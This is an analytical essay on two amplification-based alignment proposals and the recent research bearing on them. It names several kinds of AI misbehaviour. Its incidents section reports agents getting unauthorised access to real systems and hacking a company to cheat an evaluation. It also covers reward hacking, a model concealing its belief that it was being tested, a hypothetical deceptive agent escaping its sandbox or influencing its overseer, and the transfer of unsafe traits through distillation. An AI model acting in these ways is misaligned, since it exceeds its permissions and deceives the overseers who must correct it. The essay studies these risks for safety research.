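*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to advise larger ones whose weights stayed fixed. The adviser's reward depended on what the advised model produced. On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The trained adviser also raised the accuracy of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never been trained with that model. The test set had only 25 problems, but the transfer suggests that the advice contained real information and not just phrases that happened to steer GPT-4.1 mini.

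The gains were limited. In translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, an adviser raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training that model directly by RL raised it to 42.4. On competition mathematics, where the adviser knew nothing that the advised model didn't, training the adviser brought no significant improvement. Rewarding an adviser for another model's results can therefore work, at least when the adviser has something to add. But a tax calculation is either right or wrong, so these advisers had little to gain by persuading anyone of something false.

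Critic models come closer to the oversight side of proposal 10. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic with a reward that depended on whether another model's revised code passed its tests. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to comment on another model's answers to school mathematics problems, which that model then revised. When the reward again depended only on the revised answer, the critic gave more helpful comments but did not learn to reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

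Some versions of the reward made the critic too cautious, so that it encouraged the actor to leave wrong answers unchanged. A version that gave extra reward for corrections made the critic too aggressive, and the actor changed more right answers into wrong ones. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for judging the original answer correctly and then adding the reward for revisions. This matters for proposal 10 because Amp(M) relies on M for oversight as well as performance. M could raise H's score and still be a poor judge of whether an answer, or a model, is sound.

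*Critique-RL* also contains the closest thing to a joint loss. It trains the critic to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting from an earlier version of itself, which had learned by imitating examples. The penalty uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It works like the imitation term in proposal 10, except that the earlier critic stays fixed while Amp(M) improves along with M. The results show that such a mixture can train stably, but *Critique-RL* doesn't test an imitation target that changes during training or annealing the reward to zero.

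A reward for closeness can fail too. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), an adviser earned reward for matching a teacher's advice item by item, because each run of the agent it advised took about four minutes and cost about a dollar. The reward rose from 0.57 to 0.74 during training, but the answers didn't improve. The adviser had learned to recommend extracting tables for almost every question, since partial credit made that a safe guess. The reward that Hubinger wants to add would have exposed this, but it would have required running the agent. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a way to score advice and its result together. A judge sees both the criticism and the revision, and checks that the criticism identified a real weakness and that the revision fixed it.

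### Whether rewarded models stay legible

H has to be able to read M's answers, and ordinary RL on results doesn't guarantee that. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared nine recent models with human writing. All nine used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe people or animals. Both features tend to slow readers down, though the study did not test how well people understood the text. When the researchers trained a model under a penalty for length, its language became less like human language. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored better than its predecessor on 19 of 21 comparisons. Proposal 10 offers some protection because the imitation loss pulls M's wording towards a human's.

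*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested usefulness to a weaker reader more directly. The researchers gave two small models the opening parts of correct reasoning by 12 stronger ones, and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12 for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, came first. So a capable model can produce reasoning that helps weaker models, but training it to get answers right doesn't ensure that it will. Proposal 10 would make the reader's success part of the reward.

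Training one model to be both correct and clear may make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained to give solutions that a weaker model could check solved 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained only for correctness solved 80%. They called the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided it by training a solver for correctness and then a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained for both goals scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee note that the single model may also have scored lower because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

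## Training a separate RL agent and deploying only the question-answerer

In proposal 10, M earns reward only through a human, H, so it learns to change what H does. Proposal 11, amplification alongside RL, instead rewards a separate agent, π, which acts directly in the environment. M learns to predict π and explain it to H. When training ends, the developers discard π and deploy only M.

The idea goes back to a comment by Christiano on Kokotajlo's *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. Christiano said he normally imagined developers maintaining both an agent and a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows" throughout training. Each update would affect both, so they would improve together. He thought that a question-answerer added later would be worse even if the agent had no hidden goals by then. It couldn't draw on the regularities the agent had learned from its main task,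 so its answers would be less intelligent than the agent's actions. Developers need those answers to decide what to reward and what counts as catastrophic.

Another participant asked whether this would be competitive, for example whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, would have been nearly as good if DeepMind had also trained it to answer questions. Christiano thought it probably would, if done carefully. He considered two questions. The first was whether any policy can play StarCraft and answer questions while being only slightly larger than a policy that just plays. He called this a key premise of the whole project and thought it reasonably likely, because the model only has to report information it already has. The second was whether joint training could find such a policy in only slightly more time. He thought it probably could, but he offered no experimental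 evidence for either answer.

### Two models and two losses

Hubinger makes the agent and the question-answerer separate models. One can write π's loss as

loss(π) = −reward + λ₁ × risk(π)

where risk(π) is the oversight signal, Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that π will behave deceptively or catastrophically. M's loss has three parts:

loss(M) = a × distance + b × prediction loss + λ₂ × risk(M)

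Distance is the imitation loss, and risk(M) is the oversight signal for M itself. The prediction loss measures how well Amp(M) predicts π's actions and the environment's responses. For each prediction, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability Amp(M) assigned to what happened.

Suppose π is playing chess and H asks M what π is trying to do. The loss is 0.22 if M's explanation leads H to assign 80% probability to the move π then plays, and 2.3 if H assigns that move only 10%. Training adjusts M to improve H's predictions. Hubinger wants M to tell H everything H needs to understand π and match its performance. A person who can reliably predict a strong player's moves can also play them, so M should retain some of π's skill after π is removed.

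### When HCH is still the optimum

If M is HCH, all the parts of M's loss can reach their minimum together. The distance is zero, because HCH gives the same answers as a human consulting HCH. The prediction loss is as low as possible if no other adviser could help H predict better. The risk term is at its minimum if HCH isn't catastrophic. The weights then don't affect the optimum, as long as a is above zero. At a = 0, many very different models would minimise the loss, because the loss wouldn't depend on how M answers harmless questions unrelated to π.

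This improves on proposal 10, where a persuasive wrong argument might always earn more reward than anything HCH would say. But it depends on HCH being able to fully predict π and the environment.

HCH could in principle predict π perfectly if it can read π's weights. A large enough tree of people could split the arithmetic that turns π's input into an action until each person had one sum to do, and no one in the tree would need to understand π. The same method works for a simulated environment whose code is available. For the physical world, "fully predict" can only mean predicting as well as any adviser could from the same information, and a tree of people may miss patterns that a neural network would find.

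In an invented example, H's predictions lose an average of 0.5 per step with HCH's advice and 0.3 with another model's. If a and b are both 1, the other model has the lower total loss whenever its distance from HCH is under 0.2. Annealing towards imitation would make HCH the optimum again, but with the same limit on capability as in proposal 10.

Any positive weight keeps some imitation loss, but this guarantees little about a real model, which has limited capacity and never reaches the optimum. With a = 0.001, answering ordinary questions badly would barely increase M's loss, so M would use its capacity to predict π.

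### The price of a second model

The main attraction of proposal 11 is that π can be close to an ordinary RL agent. It doesn't have to imitate anyone, act through a human or ignore long-term consequences. This answers Kokotajlo fairly directly, because developers can use whatever environments and rewards work best, although π is penalized for estimated risk.

However, the developers have to train two models, and π may be hard for M to predict. Hubinger was fairly relaxed about this, describing it as "effectively just model distillation", in which one model learns from another's outputs. Distillation has since become routine. In 2025, DeepSeek passed much of the reasoning ability of R1, a model it had trained by RL, to smaller models by training them on R1's written solutions. But those models learned to copy R1's outputs directly, whereas M has to put what π has learned into words that a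 human can use. Some skill may be lost in doing so, as it was when a trained adviser improved translations from Kalamang less than direct RL training did.

Christiano was also counting on the question-answerer to save computation by reusing the agent's, which it can't do if the two are separate models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that reuses computation in this way. After Claude replies to a user, a short instruction has the same model assess whether the conversation is harmful. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a few more words of output. On Claude Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

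This supports the premise that a model can easily report some of what it knows. But the reports were mostly about what users were trying to do, and a model hiding its own intentions would have a reason to answer falsely. Proposal 11 at least puts the questions about π to a different model.

### Foreseeing rare failures

M's loss is myopic because it scores each prediction against what happens next, so in principle the overseer can check M for myopia as in plain imitative amplification. Hubinger worries that, because π plans ahead, M may have difficulty modelling it accurately without becoming a planner itself.

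Losing myopia would be especially problematic here because M also helps to oversee π. Unlike a myopic M, a far-sighted M would have an incentive to give π bad risk scores for anything hard to predict, since doing so could lower M's future prediction losses.

Overseeing π requires Amp(M) to predict whether and when π will do something catastrophic. Hubinger hopes the prediction loss will help, since it trains M to make Amp(M) good at predicting π. But a rare failure contributes very little to an average loss.

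Suppose π fails once in 10,000 steps, and Amp(M) gives failure a probability of one in a million. Compared with a predictor that knows the true rate, the average extra loss per step is

0.0001 × ln(0.0001 / 0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036

Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Over a million steps, π would fail about 100 times, and underestimating the chance of failure by a factor of 100 would increase M's total loss by about 360 nats. Improving its predictions of ordinary moves by 0.001 nats per step would reduce the total by 1,000 nats. A model with limited capacity would therefore achieve a lower loss by using that capacity to predict ordinary moves.

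If π is deceptive and waits until it can escape, it never fails in training, so the prediction loss favours predicting that it never will. Relaxed adversarial training lets the overseer reason about situations that haven't arisen, but the prediction loss can't correct those judgements because nobody observes the outcome. Developers could give failures extra weight or build environments that provoke them, which would help with failures they know how to recognise and produce.

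Hubinger's hope is more reasonable if π's goal affects many of its ordinary choices. M might then have to model the goal to predict those choices well, and Amp(M) could work out what π would do in other situations. But a deceptive π would try to act like an agent with a better goal, and the more it succeeded, the less M could learn from its actions.

### Knowledge that predictions don't reveal

Two years after Christiano suggested a question-answerer that knows what the agent knows, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined how to get one. The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent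 this somehow to forecast the picture correctly, but the picture still shows a diamond.

The developers therefore add a "reporter", which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
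- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

An honest question-answerer and a human simulator differ only when the system does something that people wouldn't understand, which is when the developers most need the truth. If the people labeling the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

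Proposal 11 seems to favour the human simulator by design. M's prediction loss is low if H correctly expects the camera to show a diamond. The imitation loss trains M to answer as Amp(M) would when asked whether the diamond is there. If Amp(M) would be fooled, this loss penalises M for answering honestly. Safety therefore depends on amplification making Amp(M) very hard to fool.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that amplification can guarantee this, even if it produces assistants that do science honestly and explain their findings, because gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less compute than anything resembling science. A future system might predict how proteins fold using a fraction of the compute needed by one that could also explain why they fold that way. The same could be true of π and M. An unlimited HCH might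 eventually understand everything π has learned, but an M trained with little enough compute to keep the project competitive might not.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers imitative generalization, a method close to Hubinger's prediction loss. This method searches for the change to a person's picture of the world that lets them predict best with AI assistance. It avoids the slow process of doing science, but the picture that predicts best may not include "diamond" or "robber". Similarly, M might give H a set of rules that predict π's behaviour very well but leave H unable to say whether π is doing anything wrong.

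These are worst-case arguments, since the report rejects a method as soon as someone can describe one plausible case in which the method would fail. They don't show how likely M is to become a human simulator, but they do mean that good predictions don't guarantee good oversight.

### What π can do before it is discarded

Discarding π prevents only the harm it would have done after training. Hubinger points out that a capable and deceptive π might break out of its sandbox during training, or choose its actions to influence what M learns.

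Current systems have already done something like the former, though during evaluations rather than training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. None of these systems needed a long-term plan to deceive anyone, and a π trained with few restrictions could cause similar trouble.

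Influencing M would be harder to notice. π's actions are part of M's training data, and where several actions earn the same reward, π can choose freely among them. Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that such data can transmit traits even when no one intends it. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates sequences of numbers. The experimenters remove anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes answers "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

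Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect can occur when the teacher and student began as different models, although it is much weaker then. It had seemed at first to require the same starting model. They compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median increase in that animal's probability among those students. Pythia and OLMo are families of small open models.

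| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Developers using proposal 11 could therefore reduce the risk by building M and π from different pretrained models. They might not want to, since the best available pretrained model for one is probably also the best for the other.

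Researchers disagree about the other conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and not when they trained all of the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no effect under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in a 160-million-parameter model when they trained all of its weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA or a more complex algorithm.

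The original theorem's guarantee is also limited to a student's first update when the teacher is still close to their shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee continued alignment over many steps once the teacher has moved far away, as π would after long RL training. Transfer could still happen in that case.

Evidence from agents is more worrying for this proposal. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on filtered records of an unsafe teacher's work. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the agents' commands were executed, it rose by 20.0 points over a comparable control. The students became more destructive when instructions were ambiguous but mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Results varied a lot between training runs. The students'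 scores on general tests stayed close to normal, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

M may be protected because it learns to tell H what another system will do, whereas all these students learned to produce the teacher's outputs as their own. Nief and colleagues found that whether a student shows a trait can depend heavily on context. One student trained under a prompt calling it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its replies under that prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt calling it Qwen. A trait that M picked up from π might likewise appear only when someone asks about π, though none of these experiments tested that.

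### Training models to explain other models

Nobody seems to have tested the full proposal and published the results. In the closest work, researchers train models to describe another model's internal activity. In December 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced "activation oracles", language models trained to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

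*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which Hubinger co-authored, uses a training objective closer to M's prediction loss. Two copies of a target model are trained together. The first describes an activation in ordinary text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. RL rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The text corresponds to M's explanation, and the second copy corresponds to H.

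That reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, but the explanations became more informative during training in all three Claude models the team studied. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

A loss on π's actions could miss a belief like that, because the belief need not affect anything π does in training. A loss on π's activations would at least create an incentive for M to mention it. Goodfire researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend, and built simple detectors for it. This suggests that such information is often present in the activations.

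Reading activations is also becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An overseer that saw only π's actions and written reasoning would miss more of such a model's thinking. This concern is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Lindsey says it also makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that monitor a model's activations directly. In proposal 11, Amp(M) would need such tools to work on π throughout training, when π might be learning to evade them.
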